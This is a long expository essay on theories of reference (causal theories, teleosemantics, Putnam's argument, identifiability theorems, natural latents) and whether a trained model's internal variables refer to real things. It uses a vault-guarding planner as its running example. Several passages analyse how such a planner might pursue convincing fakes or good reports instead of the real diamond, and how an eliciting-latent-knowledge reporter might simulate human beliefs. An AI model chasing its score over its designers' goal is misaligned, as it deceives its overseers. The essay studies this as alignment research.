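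In the vault example, if training included no fakes, then whenever the variable was on, there was a diamond, there was a diamond-like object and the camera showed a diamond, each with probability 1. If training did include replicas and the variable stayed off for all of them, "diamond" and "diamond-like object" both have probability 1, and Dretske takes the more specific, "diamond". If even one replica turned the variable on, "diamond" no longer qualifies. Under this theory, training on convincing fakes therefore helps the designer only if the variable rejects every one.

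Fodor objected that it shouldn't matter which fakes appeared in training. If a perfect replica would have turned the variable on then, the variable was already responding to diamonds or perfect replicas, even if training included no replicas. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to show how a state could misrepresent.

### What depends on what

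Fodor's own solution, which he calls asymmetric dependence, is that a symbol means X if Xs cause it and all its other causes depend on that link, while that link doesn't depend on them. For example, foxes trigger a person's "dog" symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped, perhaps because the person bought glasses.

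Whether the vault's variable meets the condition depends on how we imagine breaking its link with diamonds. Suppose diamonds had always been black, and the planner had learned from black ones. Clear glass would then never have triggered the variable, so the replica's link depends on the diamond's, and by the theory the variable means "diamond". Suppose instead that all diamonds turn black overnight, after the network is trained. Diamonds no longer trigger the variable but clear glass still does, so the replica's link doesn't depend on the diamond's, and the variable means something like "object that looks like this". Fodor's conditions concern how the links depend on each other now, not how the symbol was learned, which seems to favour the second answer.

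If someone cuts the cable from the camera, neither the diamond nor its image can affect the variable. If someone turns off the lights in the vault, the diamond stops producing an image, but a picture held up to the lens still turns the variable on. The diamond's effect on the variable therefore depends on the image's effect, but not vice versa, so the theory implies that the variable refers to the image.

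Dretske and Fodor both reply to this that people detect things by many routes. We can recognise a dog by sight, bark or smell, so no one pattern on the retina is necessary. A planner with a camera, a scale and a jeweller's heat probe would similarly have several ways to detect a diamond. This is one reason to give a planner varied sensors; another is that they are harder to fool. But the variable could still mean "the camera, the scale or the probe gives a diamond-like reading". Fodor can say that for people the list of routes is open-ended, and that no law of nature would mention such a list, but the list for a machine with three sensors is short.

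These theories may also have the opposite problem of not allowing enough error. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that our experiences might misrepresent the world in the same way every time. For example, objects may not really have colours, though we always see them as coloured. Theories like Dretske's and Fodor's have trouble allowing for this. In the vault example, suppose a dishonest jeweller supplied the trainers with nothing but glass stones. On the causal theories, the variable would probably mean glass and would always have been right, though the owner would say it had always been wrong.

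### What makes a network's output mean anything

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply theories of this kind to AI. In their example, a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but she can't find the answer there. The bank also tells her that, with different training data, the same program could have learned to rate people's politics or guess their favourite films.

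Cappelen and Dever therefore look for the answer outside the network, in its causal history. They adapt Kripke's account to explain how SmartCredit's output could come to mean "high risk". They think existing theories of this sort are too closely modelled on humans, and try to remove the requirements that only a human could meet. That is a sensible response to the worry that training has no intentions, but it is harder to say exactly what should replace them.

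SmartCredit also has a distality problem. Its training labels were scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. The causal history runs from people's finances, through the assessors' judgement, to the network. The output could therefore mean "this person is a high risk" or "an assessor would have called this person a high risk". These meanings differ wherever the assessors were prejudiced, and anyone who appeals to causal history to support the first has to explain why the output refers to something further back than the assessors' judgement.

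A similar dispute concerns the names that language models use. Steffen Koch argues that a model such as ChatGPT picks up names from its training text and uses them as the text's writers did, and so joins Kripke's causal chains and inherits the names' references. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that training uses the text only as data about which words tend to follow which. Similarly, what Kant meant would not affect a count of how often "and" occurs in his books.

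On this second view, ChatGPT's names refer because its designers meant it to produce true answers. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" has no intentions, but it states a truth when it works as its makers intended. The article agrees with Koch that the training text must come from people who meant something by it. An identical model that arose by chance would not state truths.

Part of the article's evidence is what ChatGPT said when asked how it works, and the article concedes that ChatGPT doesn't know this by introspection. The comparison with counting also seems too strong. To predict how a passage about a Tom Jones continues, a model must keep track of whether he is the singer or the character in the novel, while counting uses of "and" doesn't require tracking what anything refers to. Still, neither view helps much with a planner's hidden variables. Koch's causal chains run through words,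 but nobody wrote the variables, and designers' intentions concern what the whole system is for rather than any variable in particular.

### The argument from translation

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that what happens inside a model also matters. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. Models that learn from different languages arrange their points in similar patterns. Researchers have used this similarity to extract bilingual dictionaries without any example translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words in the same language. Other researchers have found similar matches between language models and models that learn from images.

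Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of reference. Weak reference is to some representation of the world, such as an image model's, and strong reference is to the world itself. The evidence from translation supports weak reference. It doesn't get a designer much further with the vault, because two planners that had only ever seen ordinary days could match perfectly while both had "diamond-like object" where we hoped for "diamond". (Putnam later argued that structure alone can never fix what a theory refers to.)

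Søgaard also gives reasons to doubt that causal history is enough. Suppose two models learn from the same text but start from different random numbers. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on the name "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, although both have the same causal history outside the machine.

Søgaard also argues against the view that a language model's words refer only once it has had further training on conversations with people. If this training left the model unchanged, two identical models would differ in whether they understood anything, which Søgaard finds absurd. But anyone persuaded by Putnam's Twin Earth already accepts something very similar, that exact duplicates can mean different things, and so may not be troubled by the identical models. Søgaard ends up with a mixed view, on which colour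 words get their reference mostly from a model's internal structure and proper names mostly from chains of use.

### Mistakes inside a network

Researchers who try to read what a network's internal quantities represent usually look for one that is active when, and only when, a certain thing is present. Wentworth and Petersen (2025) argue in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that this method runs into the disjunction problem. Suppose a picture of a cow at night activates a network's internal signal for horses. A researcher who relies on correlations will conclude that the signal stands for both horses and cows at night, but the network may have misclassified the cow as a horse. Even a researcher who had found the true horse signal might reject it because it is sometimes wrong.

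Suppose a signal in a network fires for horses and also for cows seen at night. Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at what training selected the signal to do, which is the starting point of teleosemantics. One reader proposed instead checking what the network predicts will be visible when someone shines a torch on the cow. If it assigns high probability to brown fur, it misclassified the cow as a horse. If it assigns equal probability to brown fur and black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" is a fair description of the signal.

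A designer could try this on the vault by checking whether the model predicts the heat probe reading for diamond or for glass when the variable is on for a replica. This seems to be the most practical idea in the discussion, because it can reveal a mistake without first settling which theory of reference is right. But it only works for differences that the model can predict. If the model has never learned about heat probes, or if the fake would pass every test the model represents, its predictions will be the same under both interpretations of the variable.

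Another reader thought researchers didn't need to find a variable's one right meaning, as long as they could tell what the network would do. That may be enough for predicting a network's behaviour, but a designer who plans to use the variable as a planner's goal needs more, because the planner will search for cases in which the variable doesn't match the diamond.

If the designer accepts Putnam's theory and has a certificate for every stone in the training data, they can be fairly confident that a variable tied to those stones refers to diamond. But every number in the network comes from the same training on the same stones, so the designer can't tell from this history which number, or combination of numbers, is the diamond variable. Kripke's theory has the same gap, since the label "diamond" is attached to the network's output and not to anything inside it. Dretske's and Fodor's conditions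 do differ from one variable to another, but to apply them the designer would need to know how each candidate responds to fakes that nobody has made yet.

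## Teleosemantics: reference fixed by what a variable was selected to track

Teleosemantics explains a variable's meaning by what the variable is for, rather than by what turns it on, as Dretske's and Fodor's theories do. On this view, a state in an animal's brain gets its meaning from the job that evolution or learning gave it, and a variable in a trained network would get its meaning from the job that training gave it.

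Most versions take their idea of function from biology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, a part's function is usually whatever it did in the past that made natural selection favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive. A part can have a function it fails to perform, as when a damaged pineal gland can't secrete melatonin.

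This is how the theory allows for error. If training kept the horse signal in Wentworth and Petersen's example because it detected horses, then the signal malfunctions when a cow at night sets it off, because responding to cows is not part of why the signal exists.

Several of these theories treat individual learning, like evolution, as a kind of selection that can create functions. Training a network looks similar, since it keeps the weight changes that reduce errors. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) therefore argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model's weights get their function from their role in reducing the training error.

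### Frog food or small dark things

A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the visual signal that triggers the tongue means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Evolution seems to have favoured the signal for detecting all three.

Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the animal that uses the signal, which she calls the consumer. A signal means whatever must be true for its consumer to do its job in the way that led selection to favour it. The tongue's job is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means "frog food here". When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies the same reasoning to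 monkeys' alarm calls. The call that sends monkeys up trees means "leopard" because climbing a tree is the right response to a leopard.

Karen Neander looks instead at the signal's producer, here the frog's visual system, and holds that a signal means whatever its producer has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrition, so selection can't have favoured them for detecting it, and the signal means "something small, dark and moving". On this account, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made no visual error, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand has made one.

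Millikan and Neander both answer the distality problem (why a signal means the object and not its image on the retina). Millikan can point out that the object feeds the frog and the image doesn't. Neander adds a condition about means and ends. Evolution favoured eyes that respond to patterns of light because this was a means of responding to objects, not the other way round, so the signal is about the object.

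Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show what is odd about Millikan's view. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a pleasant brain state caused by red things. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means "no snorf here", even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Neander's theory implies that it means "red".

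Millikan accepts this result. For a designer, Neander's answer is a better guide to what the kimu will do next, while Millikan's gives the condition under which doing it will turn out well. A planner that heads for anything glittering is much like the kimu with the flag.

Nicholas Shea's theory is easier to apply to a network whose parts all feed into one another, because it doesn't divide a system into producers and consumers. It starts from task functions. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to various inputs and in various conditions, and if something has stabilised it. Evolution, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival can stabilise an outcome, and a designer's purpose can take their place. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't do so robustly, but one that also closes them when the light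 changes just about does.

The next step is to explain how the system achieves the outcome. Its internal states may carry information about things in the world, or the relations between those states may mirror relations between those things, as the layout of a map does. A state represents whatever it has to match for the explanation to work.

### A planner's variables

Suppose engineers train a predictor only to forecast what the vault's camera will show. Training reduces the error

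L = Σ (forecast − actual image)²,

summed over every pixel and every moment. Forecasting images is the predictor's task function, so its variables might seem to be about images and nothing else.

Training a predictor on images alone can still select for variables about unseen things. Suppose a door closes in front of the diamond for an hour and then opens. To predict the image after the door opens, the predictor has to track whether the diamond is still there. The explanation of its success therefore has to mention an object behind the door.

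However, training can't select for every distinction. If tracking diamonds and tracking diamond-like objects lead to the same forecasts, *L* is the same for both, so training doesn't favor either.

Suppose the engineers train a planner to keep diamonds. A jeweller who never makes mistakes tests the stone every week, and the planner gets a reward if the stone is a diamond. The table outlines roughly what Millikan's and Neander's theories would imply about the variable that guides the planner.

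| What training scores | Sensors | Content on Millikan's theory | Content on Neander's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of image forecasts | Camera | Something that will look like a diamond | Something that looks like a diamond |
| The jeweller's verdict | Camera | A diamond | Something that looks like a diamond |
| The jeweller's verdict | Camera and heat probe | A diamond | Something that looks like a diamond and conducts heat like one |

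A better training signal changes what the variable refers to on Millikan's theory, and better sensors change it on Neander's. In the middle row, a glass replica that deceives the camera makes the variable false according to Millikan but true according to Neander. The planner would behave the same on either theory.

### Does this only move the problem?

The answer "a diamond" depends on assuming that the jeweller's reports are always correct, because a diamond's disappearance does not itself affect the network. The training program changes the network's weights using a number that comes from someone's report. By contrast, a frog that eats only lead pellets starves, whatever anyone believes about its diet.

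If every report during training was correct, the network got a good report exactly when it kept the diamond. To tell which of the two training selected for, we can ask what would have happened if a report had been wrong. Training would have strengthened a network that lost the diamond but got a good report, and weakened one that kept the diamond but got a bad report, so it selected for good reports. The same test gives "food" as the answer for the frog, because a frog that found food in some other form would have survived. So if we look only at the training run, teleosemantics leads to much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky's strawberry argument, in which the label is the last step in a chain of causes.

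The selection history includes the designers' choices as well as the training run. The designers hired the jeweller because they wanted diamonds, and they would replace a jeweller who passed glass. They selected for good reports as a means of keeping diamonds, which is the pattern Neander's condition requires. Their choices therefore support the reading "diamond", while the adjustments to the weights support "whatever earns a good report". The basic idea of teleosemantics doesn't determine which of the two fixes the variable's reference.

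So the theory moves part of the problem from the variable to the training signal. This is some progress, because testing a jeweller with certified stones is much easier than interpreting an unlabelled number in a network. But even if we agree with the designers that the variable means "diamond", we have only established that the planner makes an error when it accepts a fake. We need experiments to find out whether trained models pursue the score or the task when the two differ.

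### Demski's version

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Abram Demski adopts a simpler, less biological version of the theory, in which a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately.

Demski had been puzzled by the comparison of beliefs to a map and the world to a territory. A map seems to have meaning only because someone reads it, but the reader's beliefs would then need a reader of their own, and so on forever. Saying that the map carries information about the territory doesn't help, because information runs both ways. If *M* is the map and *T* the territory, their mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one from the other, is symmetric:

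I(M; T) = I(T; M).

A map of Paris is about Paris, but Paris isn't about the map. Demski's explanation is that the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the streets. Someone could also improve the fit by moving the streets, so the direction of reference depends on which of the two is selected to fit the other.

In a planner, training adjusts the predictor's variables to fit the vault while the planner's actions change the vault to fit its goal. If engineers train the whole system for reward, they may not be selecting the variables purely for accuracy. Prey animals often react as if a predator were present when none is, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. A planner might likewise learn to overestimate the number of thieves if this made it post more guards. Millikan's theory can easily account for such a variable, but it is less clear that anything has optimised it to "reflect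 accurately".

A rival view is that a map means whatever it fits best. De Blanc's method for matching the states of an old model to those of a new one roughly follows this view. Demski objects that a map may fit many things by coincidence, and that the view handles false beliefs badly. For example, a blindfolded person in Paris who thinks they are in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of their surroundings. The best-fit view also makes the meaning of each part depend on the whole. If someone writes a love letter across a map, the overall fit gets worse, but the streets on the map still mean what they did before.

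Under Demski's definition, a "yes" from the SmartVault's direct translator should mean the same thing as a "yes" from its human simulator, because both come out of the same training on the same labels. If the labels reflect where the diamond is, then the human simulator's "yes" in front of a perfect screen is a false statement about the diamond rather than a true statement about what people would believe. That seems the right way to describe the failure, but it doesn't help the owner avoid it. Demski suggests that for eliciting latent knowledge, we may care more about the raw information a system contains than about what an answer was meant to reflect.

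Lies are a further difficulty because a liar who says "the sun is green today" doesn't choose the words for their accuracy. Demski answers that a whole community keeps words tied to their meanings. If someone calls a hose a "wire", other people correct them.

### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no history of selection, so on standard teleosemantic theories his brain states have no functions and his thoughts aren't about anything, which many people find absurd.

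The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two common replies. Millikan and Neander say the intuition is mistaken, like the once natural belief that water could be something other than H₂O. Papineau says that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, so an imaginary creature can't refute it.

Demski had said that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can explain them well as optimised to fit the world. A reader, James Diacoumis, objected that nothing had optimised them, and that a theory that doesn't require such a history is no longer teleosemantics. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski replies by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process shaped it for a purpose, and structurally optimised if assuming a purpose predicts its features well, however it came about.

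Each sense has a counterintuitive consequence. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas has probably formed the symbols "1+1=2" for a moment. If structure is enough for meaning, those symbols mean that one and one make two. Requiring a history avoids this result, but it also implies that Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing. Demski adds that Swampman's thoughts would gain a history as soon as he looked around, because his brain would start correcting them. Demski regards the choice between the two senses as fairly open, and doesn't think a thermodynamic miracle matters much for AI safety.

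Whether history or structure fixes meaning does affect what an engineer could learn from inspecting a network. If history fixes it, then, as with Putnam's Twin Earth, nobody can read the meaning off the weights. (A copy of a trained network isn't a Swampman, since it has its weights because of the original's training.) If structure fixes it, all the evidence is in the network, but we would have to ask which purpose best predicts the network's features, and "tracks diamonds" and "tracks diamond-like objects" may predict them equally well.

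### The vector grounding problem

Most work that applies teleosemantics to AI is about language models. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked readers to imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistics of the messages so well that it can impersonate either correspondent, but it has never seen a coconut, so its word "coconut" seems to mean nothing. Language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a vector can be about anything beyond text, and argue that the vectors in at least some language models can be.

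Their answer, which appeared in its final form in 2026, has two conditions. The internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected for carrying that information. They think language models can easily meet the first. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. The connection is indirect, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written.

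The second condition is harder to meet. A model's immediate function is to predict the next word, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also notes that it is hard to find a function involving the world in that task. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training. Human raters rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training raises the first model's predicted score. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this process selects for internal states that help produce true answers. A model that often gets facts wrong still meets the condition, since having a function doesn't require performing it well.

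Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough to fix reference. Othello-GPT is a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its internal activity that stand for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Keeping track of the board is easier to learn than a long list of possible games, so training favours it. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that ordinary text is much messier than games, which have fixed rules and pieces.

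Another of Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiments is closer to a planner's world model. Millions of people wear an implant from birth that records everything they sense and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network has far richer data than any language model, but its task is still to predict a record. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model with pixel inputs still needs the right training history to represent more than patterns of pixels. By their argument about Othello, though, predicting the recordings might provide some of that history, much as predicting camera images does for a variable that tracks a stone behind a door.

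Coelho Mollo and Millière see a more promising case in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, movements and tasks. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot achieve a particular result. But they think such states may have "alien" contents that match no human concept. If so, a planner's variable could refer to a real category that we have no word for and that includes most diamonds and some fakes.

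### Facts or raters' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, starts from the same theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that selection in a language model never responds to the facts themselves. On this account, the model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together until fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

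Yudkowsky's strawberry argument implies that, because raters make mistakes, an internal state that tracks their beliefs will fit the ratings better than one that tracks the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the raters were instructed to reward the truth, so their mistakes are failures of a process whose purpose is accuracy. As with the jeweller, the dispute is over whether to look at what adjusts the weights or at why people set up the adjustment.

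The weights-first reading seems better at predicting what a model will have learned, since only the ratings affect the weights. It applies less well when a program checks the answers, as when a model trains on code that has to pass tests. That signal doesn't depend on a rater's beliefs, though the tests may contain mistakes.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related complaint. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from cases like the frog, which goes hungry if its detector fails, but a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through raters who already have their own connection to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer with the uranium example, since most people are connected to uranium only through other people. Cojocariu wouldn't accept this, because he thinks people can borrow meanings only after experiencing other things directly,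 as a child knows cats before learning the word. That requirement goes well beyond teleosemantics and would exclude a text-only model however its designers trained it.

The ICML paper argues that a system can understand things relevant to the world without having states directed at the world, so it doesn't conclude that models are incompetent. That may be true of answering questions, but the vault's owner fears a planner whose actions target beliefs about the diamond rather than the diamond itself.

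### Functions without a history

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that an AI system's functions are etiological, meaning that they come from its history. It argues that AI systems are artefacts, so their functions should come from what people design, deploy or use them to do. On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict words.

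A system's parts inherit this "deployment function". A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the purpose of the whole, even if the designers don't know the component exists. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so forming plates was part of the minerals' function. Similarly, a variable in a network could have the function of carrying information about diamonds even if no engineer has ever found it.

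The proposal keeps the appeal of the older theories, since a component can still fail at its job and so misrepresent. Its main argument is practical, because people who study the insides of networks usually want to know how a model will perform in its current use, and its training may have stabilised something else. A Swampman network would also pose no difficulty once someone put it to work.

But meaning would then change with the user. Suppose a jeweller uses a network to guard stones, and a film studio uses an exact copy to check that its props look right on camera. The same variable could mean "diamond" in the shop and "looks like a diamond" in the studio. This is reasonable if meaning is defined by what counts as a mistake, but the same fakes would activate the variable in both copies.

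The jeweller's purpose may also not be enough to pick out "diamond", because on days when nobody brings in a fake, a variable that tracks diamond-like objects helps guard the stones just as much as one that tracks only diamonds.

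## Theorems on when one model's variables can be translated into another's

In ordinary situations, a variable that tracks diamonds and one that tracks diamond-like objects fit the evidence equally well. Philosophers and mathematicians have proved that the problem is very general and that two models can agree on every prediction even when their variables have little in common. Other theorems give conditions under which any two good models must share a variable.

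### Too many ways to match

Around 1980 Hilary Putnam argued that the structure of a theory can never settle what its words refer to. Suppose a diamond is in a vault and a guard stands outside. We can reinterpret "the diamond" to refer to the guard and "the guard" to the diamond. We then let "is in the vault" apply to the guard whenever the diamond is in the vault, to the diamond whenever the guard is, and to everything else as usual. "The diamond is in the vault" is still true and "the guard is in the vault" is still false. If we adjust all the other words to match, every sentence keeps its truth value.

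The same reinterpretation works for a theory of any size, so adding more true sentences doesn't settle what its words refer to. A causal theorist will object that "diamond" refers to whatever has the right causal link to our use of the word. Putnam replied that "causal link" is just another phrase in the theory, which we can reinterpret along with the rest.

David Lewis answered in 1984 that the causal theorist is relying on causation itself, not on the word "causation". His own solution was that some properties are more natural than others, and therefore more eligible for words to refer to. On this view, the right interpretation is the one that best combines making the theory true with giving its words eligible referents. Lewis measured a property's eligibility roughly by how briefly we could define it in terms of fundamental physics.

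Diamond does well on this measure, because "carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms" is short, while a physical definition of "looks like a diamond to this camera" would be very long. This may explain why our word "diamond" refers to diamonds. It gives us less reason to expect the same of a trained network's variables, since training favours whatever is easy to compute from the inputs, and that need not have a short physical definition.

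### The same problem in machine learning

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved a similar result in 1999 about recovering hidden sources from mixed signals, such as two speakers' voices from two microphones. If each microphone simply adds the voices together in some proportion, an algorithm can usually separate them. If the mixing can be any smooth function, infinitely many sets of independent "sources" fit the recordings. Given two measurements x₁ and x₂, we can always construct one such set:

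y₁ = F(x₁)

y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁)

Here y₁ is the percentile of x₁ among all its possible values, and y₂ is the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. The two percentiles are independent, and together they determine both measurements. If we start from x₂ instead, we generally get a different pair. Neither pair needs to be related to the speakers.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues extended this in 2019 to networks meant to learn one variable for each feature of a scene. Suppose the size of a stone and the brightness of the vault are independent variables, z₁ and z₂, that follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A network could generate the same images from either pair, although each variable in the second pair mixes size with brightness. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found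 no reliable way to identify, without labels, the ones whose variables matched individual features.

Researchers can recover the right variables if they add assumptions. They might assume, for example, that they have data from interventions. If someone changes the lighting and leaves the stone alone, z₂ changes and z₁ doesn't, whereas both of the mixed variables change. Theorems show that enough interventions of this kind, under some further conditions, determine each variable up to its name and scale. Several views of the same scene can also help, as can a measurement of something, such as the time of day, that shifts the hidden variables in a known way. Other theorems assume limits on how the hidden variables can produce the data.

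These assumptions help less with fakes, because most of the theorems require the observations to contain all the information about the hidden variables, even if in scrambled form. A replica that produces the same readings as the real object on every sensor violates this requirement, and swapping it in during training is an intervention that doesn't change the data.

Researchers who can look inside a network can test a proposed match in a different way. They replace the part of the network's state that supposedly encodes some variable with the corresponding part from another run, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map between the network and the algorithm can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm, which makes the test nearly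 meaningless. In one experiment they found maps that passed the test perfectly on a language model with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

This is possible because, as long as the network's state preserves its input, a complicated map can itself decode the input, run the algorithm, and write back a state that produces the required output.

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, especially linear ones, which requires some reason to think that networks store concepts linearly. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives two conditions under which language models should. The words that might come next must vary enough, and the text so far must almost determine the concepts behind it. The model's internal vector for a text *x* is then approximately

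f(x) ≈ A · (log-probabilities of the concepts, given x) + b,

where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text. The second condition again excludes the awkward cases, because a text, or an image, that leaves it unclear whether a stone is real does not nearly determine the answer.

### Variables that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) restricts the variables rather than the map. It grew out of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. According to *Natural Abstraction*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, where much of this research appears, the hypothesis is that only a small summary of most systems matters to things far away, that these summaries are the concepts people normally use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries.

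One argument for it comes from how people learn words. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) points out that there are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte images. To learn an arbitrary rule about which of them contain a dog, a child would need about that many labelled examples, but children need only a handful. They must therefore do nearly all the learning before anyone says "dog", by noticing patterns that other people notice too.

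In the theorems, two agents, Alice and Bob, each model the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions about the observables, but Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with a latent variable Λᴮ, and the two latents may look completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers.

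They require each agent's latent to satisfy a condition called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

This means that the latent accounts for everything the observables have to do with each other. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. Redundancy is the opposite kind of condition, and requires that we can work out the latent from either observable alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

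A natural latent is one that satisfies both.

The central result is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator, so the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and R is redundant, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given Λ. Both equal R, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so once we know Λ, only one value of R is possible.

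It follows that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Only a natural latent guarantees this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's, so the two latents contain the same information under different labels.

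Temperature is the standard example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Collisions wipe out every other connection between the regions, so temperature is a mediator. It is also redundant, because we can measure it very precisely in either region. Bob may never have heard of temperature and describe the gas with an enormous list of velocities. But if his description accounts for what the regions have in common, we can calculate the temperature from it.

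For variables like this, the helper seems able to avoid its dilemma by using its own model and still working out the quantity the human cares about. The theorem only guarantees that a translation exists, though. Calculating a temperature from a list of velocities is easy, but the translation from a trained network's variables might be extremely long, and someone would still have to find it.

### A thousand coin flips, twice

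Few real variables satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If the mediation error is ε_med and the redundancy error is ε_red, then

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(R | Λ) is the average uncertainty about R that remains once we know Λ.

In one example, Carol has a coin whose bias she considers equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times.

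The bias perfectly mediates between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median, except when the coin is close to fair. The bias has about a 6% chance of being within 0.03 of one half, and in that range the second batch leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty about the first batch's median. This suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

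The theorem therefore implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. We can halve this figure because Carol can compute the first batch's median exactly from that batch, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts.

### When there is nothing to share

A natural latent need not exist. Suppose Carol flips the coin only three times and we treat each flip as a separate observable. The bias is still a mediator, but nobody can work it out from one flip. No other variable is a natural latent either. A redundant variable would have to be a function of the first flip alone, so it would be either constant or equivalent to that flip. The other two flips don't reveal how the first one landed, so the variable must be constant, and a constant doesn't mediate between the flips.

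Noise causes a similar problem. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects natural latents to two older ideas in information theory. Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people could each extract from their own observations and be certain they agreed on. Aaron Wyner asked how much information it takes to explain everything the observations have in common. Suppose one camera shows a diamond half the time, and a second camera gives the same reading apart from random errors.

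| Second camera's error rate | Bits that both cameras reveal with certainty | Bits that one camera gives about the other | Bits needed to explain all the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

The zero appears because any noise makes every combination of readings possible. A rule that always gives the same answer for both cameras must then give the same answer for every reading, so its answer carries no information. Replacing just 1% of the second camera's readings with random ones is enough to cause this, even though each camera still gives 0.955 bits of information about the other. An exact natural latent exists only if all three quantities are equal, which almost never happens outside made-up examples.

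So in practice the question is how good an approximation can be. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives an equation that holds for any latent and any two observables:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

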